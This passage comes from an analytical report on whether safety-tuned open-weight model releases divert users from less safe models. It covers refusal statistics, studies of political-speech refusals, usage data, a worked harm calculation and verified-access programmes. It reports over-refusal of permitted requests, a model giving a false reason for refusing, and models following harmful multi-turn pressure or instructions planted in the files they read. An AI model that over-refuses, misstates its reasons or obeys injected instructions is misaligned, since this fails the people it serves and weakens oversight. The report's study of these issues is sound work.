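| Qwen 3.8 Max | 2.3% | 79.6% | 71.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 2.2% | 71.7% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.7% | 48.8% | 50.5% |

The two American models refused ordinary prompts about twice as often as the Chinese ones, a difference of only about two prompts in 100. Some of the refusals were probably justified, because WildChat's filtering doesn't remove every harmful prompt. Most people would hardly notice the difference, but someone who has just left a hosted service over refusals is likely to ask about sensitive subjects, where models refuse far more often.

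Reflection reports that its own model, Beam, refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests, the highest rate among the open models in the comparison. Beam complied with 87.7% of clearly harmless requests on the same sensitive subjects, but with only 70.8% of grey-area requests that Reflection's own policy allows. Users with legitimate but delicate requests would therefore not have got what they asked for almost three times in ten. The security manager's request for phishing messages probably falls in that grey area, and may go beyond what the policy allows.

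Sexual fiction is a clearer problem for gpt-oss. A novelist who wants an explicit scene would probably do better with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which refused about half of the disallowed sexual requests. Muse Glimmer also refused fewer of them than gpt-oss did, even though it was stricter about hacking, so developers can apparently relax limits on sexual content without relaxing those on hacking. These figures cover more than lawful fiction, though, because Reflection's category also includes sexual content about real people without their consent and about characters whose age is unclear.

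Reflection has an interest in these comparisons because its model competes with all the others, but it gains less from how it ranks gpt-oss and the Chinese models relative to one another. Its automated judge also agreed with the majority of human raters on 91.5% of a sample of responses.

A model that refuses more in conversation isn't necessarily safer when it works as an agent. Reflection tested models with an automated user that opened with a legitimate task and then pushed for something harmful over as many as 15 turns. gpt-oss-120b went along with the harmful goal in 47.0% of cases, compared with 18.6% for Muse Glimmer, 13.7% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 7.0% for Kimi K3. The scenarios excluded hacking and weapons of mass destruction. Someone who picks gpt-oss-120b over Kimi K3 for agent work may get more refusals of ordinary questions and weaker protection against the kinds of misuse tested.

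### Political criticism

Refusals of political speech are different because the request is usually lawful where the user lives and may not break any published rule. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, studied these refusals in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (March 2026). Researchers sent requests to ten models from six companies. They chose five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US).

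The researchers picked four targets in each place, such as a named leader or the government as a whole. They used seven request templates and repeated every request five times, which produced 13,524 usable responses. Two templates were for critical material (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick), three were for yes-or-no opinions, and two were for content that justified violence or made fun of it. The researchers wrote in English from an Australian internet address and switched off the cloud companies' extra filters, so the refusals came from the models or from whatever their developers had built in.

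On average, the models refused 14% of requests for critical material about the permissive places and 34% about the restrictive ones. The same gap didn't appear for opinions, which the models refused 41% of the time in both groups, or for violent content, which they nearly always refused. The averages hide large differences between models:

| Model | Access | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
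|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Hosted | 16% | 59% |
| GPT-5.2 | Hosted | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Hosted | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | Hosted | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Open weights | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Open weights | 4% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Open weights | 0% | 30% |

All three open-weight models refused about a third of the requests about restrictive places, so an Australian who wants a flyer against the King of Thailand would do better with one of two hosted models than with any of these three. Users refused by one hosted service can also try another, which may have different rules.

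The study also found that models give unreliable reasons for refusing. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to write flyers against Xi Jinping and the Saudi crown prince, sometimes claiming that it never criticises political leaders, but wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump. A user who believes the stated reason may think the request breaks a rule when the refusal is a mistake.

The Oversight Board warns that it used only a few prompts and can't determine what caused the differences. It didn't test gpt-oss or the Muse models. GPT-5.2 treated the two groups evenly, but that is weak evidence about gpt-oss, which OpenAI released half a year before that version of GPT-5.2. A safety-tuned release could probably satisfy these users without much risk, because a critical flyer isn't dangerous the way a phishing kit is.

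### What people use open models for

Many users reach open models through OpenRouter, whose traffic shows how people use different companies' models. Aubakirova, Atallah and Clark (2026) analysed 100 trillion tokens of this traffic in *State of AI*. By late 2025, open models handled about 30% of the tokens, up from almost nothing in 2024. Roleplay made up 52% of open-model use, and programming another 15% to 20%.

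The large share of roleplay is consistent with people turning to open models for things that hosted services restrict, but roleplay also includes fantasy adventures, which no hosted service would refuse. Roleplay can run to thousands of messages, so it may account for most of the tokens but not most of the people. Someone who chats with a character every evening also has a good reason to prefer a cheap model.

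If much of that roleplay is sexual, gpt-oss is a poor substitute for the models these users have now. These users also differ from the security professionals who appear in most arguments for the strategy. A developer could reach many more open-model users, with less risk, by loosening its rules on fiction than by loosening those on hacking.

Download counts are less informative than OpenRouter's traffic because they don't show how people use a model. They do show that an open model can be popular despite having safeguards, since gpt-oss-120b has millions of downloads a month. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is also very popular, but it is much smaller and runs on far cheaper hardware, so its downloads don't show that people prefer weaker safeguards. Muse Spark Open is so new that its early downloads would probably reflect curiosity as much as regular use.

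Running models on one's own computer leaves even fewer traces. Michigan Public reports only anecdotes, such as claims by several X users that they had used altered models to make pornography.

### Security teams that switched

Hugging Face's move to GLM-5.2 in July 2026 is the best-documented case of a refusal leading a user to an open model. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it first asked leading hosted models to help reconstruct an attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. The log contained real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the blocked models as Claude Opus and Fable.

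Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. It says this also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials on its own systems. It advises other defenders to choose and check a model they can run themselves before an attack, but adds that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

This case makes it unusually easy to separate the motives for switching. Hugging Face tried to send the log to an outside service, so privacy can't have been its main reason. Price can't have been either, unless the company's view of cost changed during the emergency. But Hugging Face isn't a typical user, since it has the staff and hardware to run a very large model. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) also describes the attack as among the first few documented autonomous AI attacks,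 though defenders have to examine malicious code after ordinary attacks too.

The disclosure doesn't explain why Hugging Face chose GLM-5.2 over other open models. Refusals might not have ruled out gpt-oss, which never refused in OpenAI's own hacking tests. Its weakness against hidden instructions could have been a bigger problem, since an attacker can plant instructions in the files a defender asks a model to read. In two of Reflection's tests, gpt-oss carried out such instructions in 32.5% and 38.6% of cases, while GLM-5.3, the successor to the model Hugging Face used, did so in 0.1% and 0%. A short warning in the developer's instructions reduced gpt-oss's rates to 5.2% and 11.6%.

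In a smaller case, an anonymous customer of Kagi, a search company that offers several companies' models, posted as KagiFeedbackDuder about wanting a disguised version of a well-known web attack to test a firewall at work. Every model on offer refused except DeepSeek. The customer reported being refused a few times a week, but thought the hardware for running a model as large as DeepSeek R1 was out of reach for consumers. The post is undated and unverified. If it is accurate, the customer switched to a permissive model without downloading anything.

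### Refusals, price and privacy as reasons to switch

Surveys could show how often refusals cause people to switch, but the available one covers chat services, not downloaded models. For *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) collected 388 responses in late 2025, mostly through Reddit and professional networks. When they asked about the most frustrating limitation of AI chat models, 26 of 170 answers (15.3%) concerned censorship, including refusals of legitimate requests. Only invented facts came up more often, at 22.4%.

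People who complain about a service's refusals may still use it. More than 80% of active users in the survey used at least two services, so many of them can take a refused request to another service and return to the first for everything else. Users may therefore switch services only for individual requests, which a count of lost customers would miss.

Grok, a hosted service, is the survey's clearest example of people choosing a service for its content rules. The 26 Grok users surveyed rated content policy their most important reason for adopting it, at 3.69 out of 5. DeepSeek users rated recommendations from other people highest. Neither group is large, and Awan and colleagues recruited people who follow technology closely.

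Price also matters. Among 69 people who paid for ChatGPT, 20.3% said they would switch to a competitor if the price rose by a quarter. That is slightly more than the share of answers that complained about censorship, but the two figures can't show which motive is stronger, because the first measures what people expect they would do and the second measures what annoys them.

OpenRouter's data narrows down the reasons a little further. OpenRouter users send their prompts over the internet to somebody else's computer, so offline use can't explain why they choose an open model there, and the wish to keep data in-house can't explain much. That leaves price, quality and the model's willingness to answer. People who run models at home may well also want privacy or offline use, but their reasons are harder to study because nobody records their requests.

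A routing service could measure the effect of refusals more directly by counting how often customers send almost the same request to a second model within minutes of a refusal, and recording which model they pick. It could also separate the effect of refusals from that of price by comparing these customers with others who switched after a normal answer, since both groups would face the same prices.

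## Whether a release diverts users or adds capability

A safety-tuned release can draw some people away from less safe models and give others an ability they didn't have before. Most releases will probably do both. Whether a release reduces harm overall depends on how many people are in each group, what they would otherwise have used, and how much damage each person could do with the model.

### A simple calculation

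Suppose M people switch to the new model from a less safe open model, and N people come to it from a monitored hosted service or from using no AI. Three averages describe the harm per person:

- h0 for people using the less safe open model
- h1 for people using the new model, counting both intact and stripped copies
- h2 for people using a monitored service or no AI

The release then changes total harm by:

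M(h1 − h0) + N(h1 − h2)

A negative result means less harm. The first term is negative if the safeguards work for most of the people who switch. The second term is usually positive, because nobody monitors a downloaded copy.

The numbers in the next table are invented. One unit is the harm an average member of the group would do with the less safe open model.

| | Ordinary users | Determined misusers |
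|---|---|---|
| M, from a less safe open model | 1,000 | 100 |
| N, from a monitored service or no AI | 500 | 50 |
| h0 | 1 | 1 |
| h2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| h1 | 0.29 | 1.1 |
| M(h1 − h0) | −710 | +10 |
| N(h1 − h2) | +95 | +50 |
| Net change | −615 | +60 |

Among the ordinary users, 90% keep an intact copy, which does 0.2 units of harm, and 10% use a stripped copy, which does 1.1, so their average is 0.29. The misusers all use stripped copies, so their average is 1.1. A stripped copy does slightly more harm than the older model because the new model is slightly more capable.

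If a unit of harm counted the same in both groups, the release would reduce harm by 555 units. But a unit from a fraudster or a would-be poisoner may well be worse than a unit from an office worker who gets careless advice. The release does net harm if a unit in the second group is more than about ten times as bad as one in the first (615 divided by 60). That is not a large ratio if the second group includes even one person with a realistic chance of killing thousands.

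More than 55% of ordinary users would have to use stripped copies before the release increased harm in that group. The result depends much more on where the users come from than on tampering. If only 100 had switched from a less safe model, and the same 500 had come from elsewhere, the net change would be +24.

Misusers who had not been using an open model account for 50 of the 60 extra units from misusers. Stripped copies of other models are already free, so it is unclear why these people hadn't downloaded one. Some may have weak hardware, and some may first hear of open models through publicity around a big launch. If no such people exist, misusers add only 10 units, and the weight needed to make the total harmful rises to about 62.

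The new model's capability also matters. In the next table, only the harm done with a copy stripped of its safety tuning changes.

| Harm per person with a stripped copy | Net, ordinary users | Net, misusers | Weight at which the total turns harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (no better than existing open models) | −630 | +45 | 14 |
| 1.1 (slightly better) | −615 | +60 | About 10 |
| 2.0 (much better) | −480 | +195 | About 2.5 |

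A release is therefore easier to defend if people can already download an equally capable model. The calculation leaves out benefits, such as defenders using the model to fix flaws, and anything other developers later build from the model.

### Where the models ranked at release

In late 2025, Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* compared the main developers of open models, using scores from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis as a rough guide to quality. It rated none of that year's American releases, including gpt-oss, as highly as the top Chinese models. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, estimated at the time that Alibaba's Qwen family roughly matched all American open models combined. Gpt-oss scored slightly higher than other open models on some of OpenAI's own biology tests, but it did not exceed the general ability already available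 in open models.

Muse Glimmer did not lead either. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that it scored 35 on the company's Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. The slightly smaller Qwen3.6 27B scored 38.

It is harder to tell whether Muse Spark Open diverts users or adds capability. Meta calls it the most capable American open-weight model to date, which doesn't rule out better Chinese models. The Indian Express' *Meta’s open-weight gambit points to AI’s changing global play* reports that Kimi K3, GLM 5.3 and Qwen3.8 all scored higher than Muse Spark Open on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of how well agents complete coding tasks. One coding test is weak evidence for ranking the models, and the newspaper doesn't say who ran the test.

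An independent score would be stronger evidence, but Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* did not show one for Muse Spark Open on 20 November 2026. The page displayed twelve models, all Chinese. Muse Spark Open was missing either because it scored below the twelfth or because Artificial Analysis had not tested it. The hosted Muse Spark 1.2 scored 57 in August, but on an older version of the index, and Meta gave the open version further safety training that may have changed its abilities.

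Whatever rank the model had in mid-October, a stronger one soon arrived. On 23 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, would lead the open-weight models. Artificial Analysis reported that by 17 November Kimi scored 46 on the current index, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was second with 33. Someone who wants the most capable open model and doesn't care about safeguards would now probably choose Kimi.

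These rankings suggest that neither company's releases did much to raise the general ability of the best models people could download. They are weaker evidence about dangerous abilities, since a model could rank fifth overall and first at virology. They also don't account for the hardware needed to run a model. Someone with one graphics card who wants to misuse a model gains nothing from Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion weights, but could gain from a small model that is unusually good for its size.

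A model that ranks modestly among open models is also less useful for diverting users. Someone who wants the best open model has little reason to leave a Chinese one for a weaker American one, but a model strong enough to attract that user gives misusers new capability. A developer can reduce this trade-off by competing on qualities that matter little to misusers, such as reliability, support and a country of origin that employers accept.

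Understanding AI spoke to several people whose organisations could not use Chinese open models for branding or compliance reasons. Such a firm may welcome gpt-oss, but gpt-oss has not diverted it from DeepSeek, because it wasn't using DeepSeek. It would count among the N people if it came from a hosted service, or among the M people if it had used an older, less safe American model. Airbnb is closer to the kind of user the strategy needs. Its chief executive said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Qwen because it was fast, cheap and good enough. He would presumably want the same from a replacement.

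### Building other models from a released one

A release can also add capability through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the output of another. Someone who distils a hosted model pays for every answer and normally sees only the text, and the company may notice the traffic and close the account. With the weights, they can privately generate as many answers as their computers allow. They can also read the probability the model gave to each possible next token, and training on these probabilities teaches the new model more than training on the chosen words alone.

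The licences of all four models permit this, and a ban would be hard to enforce because the developer would have to work out a finished model's training data from the model itself.

How much capability a developer gains by training on another model's outputs depends on the models it already has. Moonshot would gain little general ability from gpt-oss, which is weaker than its own models, but a small company without a good teacher model could gain a lot. Even a strong teacher doesn't always help much. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on a stronger model's successful hacking attempts and saw almost no improvement.

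Developers disagree about how far distillation explains the success of Chinese models. According to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied the US government for help against rivals that distil their models on a large scale. Yet Lawfare reported that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that distillation could not explain away the performance of Kimi K3. His view deserves some weight because it weakens his employer's complaint. In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, Lambert accepts that distillation helps open models keep up on benchmarks but doubts that it helps much. If they are right, an open release gives rivals less help than the lobbying implies.

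If a developer trains a new model on thousands of gpt-oss answers and leaves the refusals in, the model will probably learn to refuse some of the same requests as well as picking up skills. But a developer who wants a permissive model can delete the refusals from the examples or use a copy of gpt-oss that has been modified not to refuse. Meta distilled Muse Glimmer from Muse Spark but still gave it its own safety training, so Meta apparently did not expect distillation alone to carry over the safeguards.

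TechCentral.ie reports that Alexandr Wang would still welcome foreign developers adopting Muse Spark Open's core principles. If a Chinese company built on the model and kept its safety training, the company's users would get safeguards from a developer they never chose. The calculation leaves out this possible benefit, which depends on a rival keeping restrictions it is free to remove.

### What evidence of diversion would look like

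The most direct evidence that a safety-tuned release diverts users would be a fall in the use of less safe models after the release, beyond any that would have happened anyway. Neither OpenAI's study of gpt-oss nor Meta's launch post for Muse Spark Open includes such a before-and-after comparison.

High adoption is weaker evidence of diversion. A commentary carried by PodRocket, a site about software development, argues that people widely adopt a model if it performs well enough, comes from an American laboratory and has a truly permissive licence. Its examples are gpt-oss, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 and Google's Gemma 4. This suggests that people will choose such models, but it doesn't show which models they left, and new gpt-oss users could all have come from ChatGPT.

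A researcher could start by tracking weekly downloads of DeepSeek R1, the larger Qwen models and their stripped versions for a few months before and after gpt-oss came out on 5 August 2025. A drop alone would be weak evidence that gpt-oss drew users away, because Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking had come out only weeks earlier and would also have taken users from older models. Comparing models of different sizes would help. The smaller gpt-oss model competes with others that run on a good laptop, but hardly at all with 4-billion-weight models made for phones. If downloads of less safe models fell among laptop-sized models but held steady among phone-sized ones, gpt-oss would be a more likely cause.

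Market growth also makes changes in share hard to interpret. Suppose downloads of less safe models rise from 10 million to 12 million a month while all open-model downloads rise from 20 million to 30 million. The less safe models' share falls from 50% to 40%, but the release may have diverted nobody and only brought in new users. Separating diverted users from new ones requires an estimate of what would have happened without the release, which download counts alone can't provide.

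### The case for release

The best argument for releasing a safeguarded open model is that less safe ones, such as DeepSeek's, are already available and will remain so. Withholding it leaves people who want an open model with fewer safeguarded options. Fortune (2026) reports that Zuckerberg presents Meta's open models as critical to challenging those of DeepSeek and Moonshot.

Some security experts think the dangerous abilities have already spread as well. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, warned that AI was speeding up attacks and told organisations to prepare. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interprets this as an admission that governments can no longer restrict powerful offensive tools to well-meaning users. He agrees, because free open-weight models have closed much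 of the gap with the best hosted ones. On that view, another release adds little to what attackers can do, and defenders may as well have it.

Hugging Face's switch to GLM-5.2 is the usual example. *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, a letter published by the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, uses it to dispute the idea that closed models are the safe ones. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* argues more broadly that an organisation that runs open components on its own systems can decide which tools an agent may use and can read its logs afterwards. Hugging Face argues that human oversight means little if the human can't see what the agent did.

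Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Microsoft's Satya Nadella make economic arguments, according to ORF America's *Why OpenAI's Hugging Face Hack is Part of a Wider Problem*. Huang says that cheap, portable open models bring AI to more firms, and Nadella warns that the technology will be unstable if its value stays with the few companies that build it. Both have a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells the chips that run open models and Microsoft sells hosting for them.

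Much of this supports open models in general, and the case for a safety-tuned one needs a further argument. Hugging Face could already use GLM-5.2. A new American release would have been an improvement only if it had helped Hugging Face just as much while refusing more real attackers, and a downloaded model has great difficulty telling Hugging Face's requests from an attacker's. The argument is stronger for users whose needs don't resemble an attacker's, such as a biologist working on a harmless protein or a company that wants an assistant for its staff.

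### The case against release

The main objection is that a release is permanent. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel start from this in *Beyond the Binary* (2026) and argue that current regulation is not equipped for the risks. But they reject the choice between fully open and fully closed as too simple.

The permanence of a release matters more because the numbers are uncertain. Nobody has measured M or N, and the weight on misusers could plausibly be 5 or 500. A developer that waits can still release the model next year if the danger turns out to be small, but it can't undo a release. Waiting also has a downside, because refused users keep downloading other models in the meantime, and a year-old open model attracts fewer of them.

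*Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) warns more specifically that open models let a wider range of people automate and scale up attacks, both by speeding up the writing of malware and by improving social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access. The phishing fraudster illustrates the second problem. The paper's main example is DeepSeek-R1, which showed offensive ability in tests by MITRE, an American research organisation. But DeepSeek-R1 also supports the opposing view, that gpt-oss diverts users rather than adding capability, because it was available before gpt-oss.

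Epoch AI, a research institute, disagrees with Uren about how far the most dangerous skills have spread. In an analysis written after the July incident, it describes Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as very large leaps in the ability to break into realistic systems. Open-weight models did not yet have this level of ability, so people could get it only through the two companies' access programmes. The two views may be partly compatible. Open models could be close to the best hosted ones at finding single flaws but still far behind at chaining several exploits into one intrusion, which is the skill Epoch AI stresses. If so, publishing the weights of an older or smaller model adds little to what users can already do, but publishing those of a model at the level of Mythos would give them an ability that access programmes still restrict.

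Lambert, a committed defender of open models, concedes part of this. He considers the earlier fears about GPT-4 hypothetical, especially those about biology, but thinks an open model as capable as Mythos is a more nuanced case because the risk to computer systems is real and present. On 30 October 2026, after a run of critical vulnerability disclosures that became known as "Black October", he asked in the title of an Interconnects post whether he had been wrong about open models and cyber risks.

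Opponents of release also have commercial interests. ORF America reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied US regulators to restrict open models, citing security risks. Lawfare repeats a claim from one unnamed source close to the Trump administration that leading laboratories or their allies ask for a ban every three to five months. It also notes that capable open models undermine those companies' business. These interests don't make the security argument wrong, but they are a good reason to prefer tests by people who sell neither open nor hosted models.

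The two sides disagree more about future releases than about gpt-oss. When gpt-oss came out, it trailed the best open models in general ability, and OpenAI's tests found that it added little danger. It would be much harder to use the same arguments to defend releasing a model that was the best in the world at hacking or virology.

### A framework for marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out a method for assessing what a release adds in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). It has six steps, which apply to the fraudster as follows:

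1. **Identify the threat.** He sends personalised phishing messages in Portuguese to customers of a particular bank.
2. **Assess the existing risk.** Without the new model he could write the messages himself, buy a kit or trick a hosted model into helping.
3. **Assess the existing defences.** Email filters catch many messages, browsers warn about fake sites, and the bank can delay suspicious transfers.
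4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** A good study would compare how many customers fall for messages written with the new model and with the older tools.
5. **Ask how easily people can defend against the new risk.** The bank could train its filter on messages that the same model generates.
6. **State the uncertainty and assumptions.** The answer may change if the fraudster speaks poor Portuguese or if the model can run the whole campaign by itself.

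The third and fifth steps are easy to skip, but they can change the answer. If the hard part of a scam is getting money out of the bank, better-written messages add little to the harm. In biology the defences are slower and weaker, so the same gain in a model's skill could matter much more. Kapoor and colleagues concluded in 2024 that existing research was insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons.

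OpenAI's work on gpt-oss covers most of these steps but includes much less on how well society could defend itself. Wallace and colleagues also say they gave added harm more weight than OpenAI had in previous releases, because a developer can do little once an open model is out. That seems at least as good a reason to give absolute risk more weight, since any error in estimating the added harm would be permanent.

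### Many small steps

In OpenAI's own study, Wallace and colleagues also raise Özcan and colleagues' objection that small additions can add up. They warn that successive open releases could push the frontier to High or Critical levels without any single release standing out, and they advise developers to consider absolute risk as well as the risk each release adds.

Small increases in harm from successive releases can add up quickly. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, an online tracker, lists 324 open models, of which only 23 beat every earlier open model on the Artificial Analysis index. If each of those 23 had increased the harm a determined misuser could do by 5% (an invented figure), together they would have roughly tripled it (1.05^23 ≈ 3.07), even though each developer could truthfully report a small addition. The other 301 models would have added nothing by this measure, although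 some may have been cheaper to run.

One reply is that a single developer can't stop the series of releases. If Meta had withheld Muse Spark Open, Moonshot would still have launched Kimi K3.1 Pro eight days later. This is convincing for a model that trails the best ones, because releasing it doesn't advance the frontier. It is less convincing for the leading model, because withholding it would delay the next advance at least until another developer caught up. If every leader reasons this way, none of them will stop, so the reply supports a rule that binds them all.

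A second reply is that defences also improve. Defenders can use each new open model to find flaws before attackers do, and today's email filters catch messages that would have got past the filters of 2021, so counting only attackers' gains would exaggerate the danger. But defenders have to install their improvements, and a hospital with old software may take years to benefit from a tool that an attacker can use the same day. Wallace and colleagues recommend wider investment in technologies that make society more resilient, which suggests they don't expect defences to keep up automatically.

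Developers could also keep the marginal test but compare each release with the tools of a set year. The 5% steps would then add up and eventually exceed the limit. OpenAI's definition of High in biology already works this way, with 2021 as its reference. But OpenAI allows an exception when another developer has released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. If companies used such exceptions freely, the limit would still rise as frontier models improved.

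### Keeping the same users on hosted models

A company can also try to keep refused users from leaving. With the invented numbers above, a person who moves from a less safe open model to a safety-tuned one does 0.71 units less harm on average, while one who stays on a monitored service does 0.9 units less. A hosted service would need to keep only about 680 of the 1,000 ordinary users to match the release's net benefit of 615 units, and it would do so without giving misusers the weights. The 0.9 figure may be too high, since a service that answers more questions will also let more harm through.

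Verified access is one way to do this. According to *Scaling Verified AI Access for Cyber Defenders*, an online summary of an OpenAI announcement, the company has extended its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to thousands of defenders and gives them GPT-5.4-Cyber, a more permissive model for defensive work such as taking apart compiled programs. This would suit the security manager with the email filter, because her company can vouch for her and OpenAI could look into her account if she started sending messages to real bank customers.

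OpenAI is more cautious with its strongest models. When it announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it limited the model's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, Fortune (2026) reported. The group included the US government and companies in the trusted-access programme, but OpenAI declined to name the organisations. It planned to extend access later through Daybreak Blue, another programme for defenders. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, which a developer can't do with a downloaded model. Selling defensive security work is a main priority for OpenAI's new chief revenue officer, so the company has a commercial reason to widen access despite its safety concerns.

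A small firm may not qualify or may have to wait, and a user in a country that the provider distrusts may never get access. Hugging Face gained access only after it finished the urgent work with GLM-5.2. Verification also doesn't help CrowdFense's researchers, who prefer local models for privacy, or a novelist who would rather not show identification to get help with an erotic story.

**Fewer wrongful refusals** would help people who never apply for special access. In biology tests by Weidener and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 refused far more harmless requests than Opus 4.6 with no gain on the riskiest ones, which suggests that wrongful refusals could be reduced. A company that reversed such a change would keep some legitimate users with little apparent loss of safety. It would not help the security manager, because that phishing request reads the same as the fraudster's.

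OpenAI has recently made its hosted models stricter. In the company's tests of jailbreaks for hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI expected the new safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants, and warned that they may slow or stop legitimate work, including some with no obvious connection to security. Stricter services probably send more people to open models, so a safety-tuned release could divert more of them. But gpt-oss lacks the abilities of Astra that some defenders need. Of these options, only verified access could meet that need.

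A company can combine verified access, better-judged refusals and an open release, but each changes who is left for the others. Once the first two have kept most legitimate users, a larger share of those who still leave will be people who can't prove a good purpose or don't want to be monitored. Some of them value privacy, and others are fraudsters. An open release would then have fewer ordinary users to divert, while misusers could download it as easily as before.
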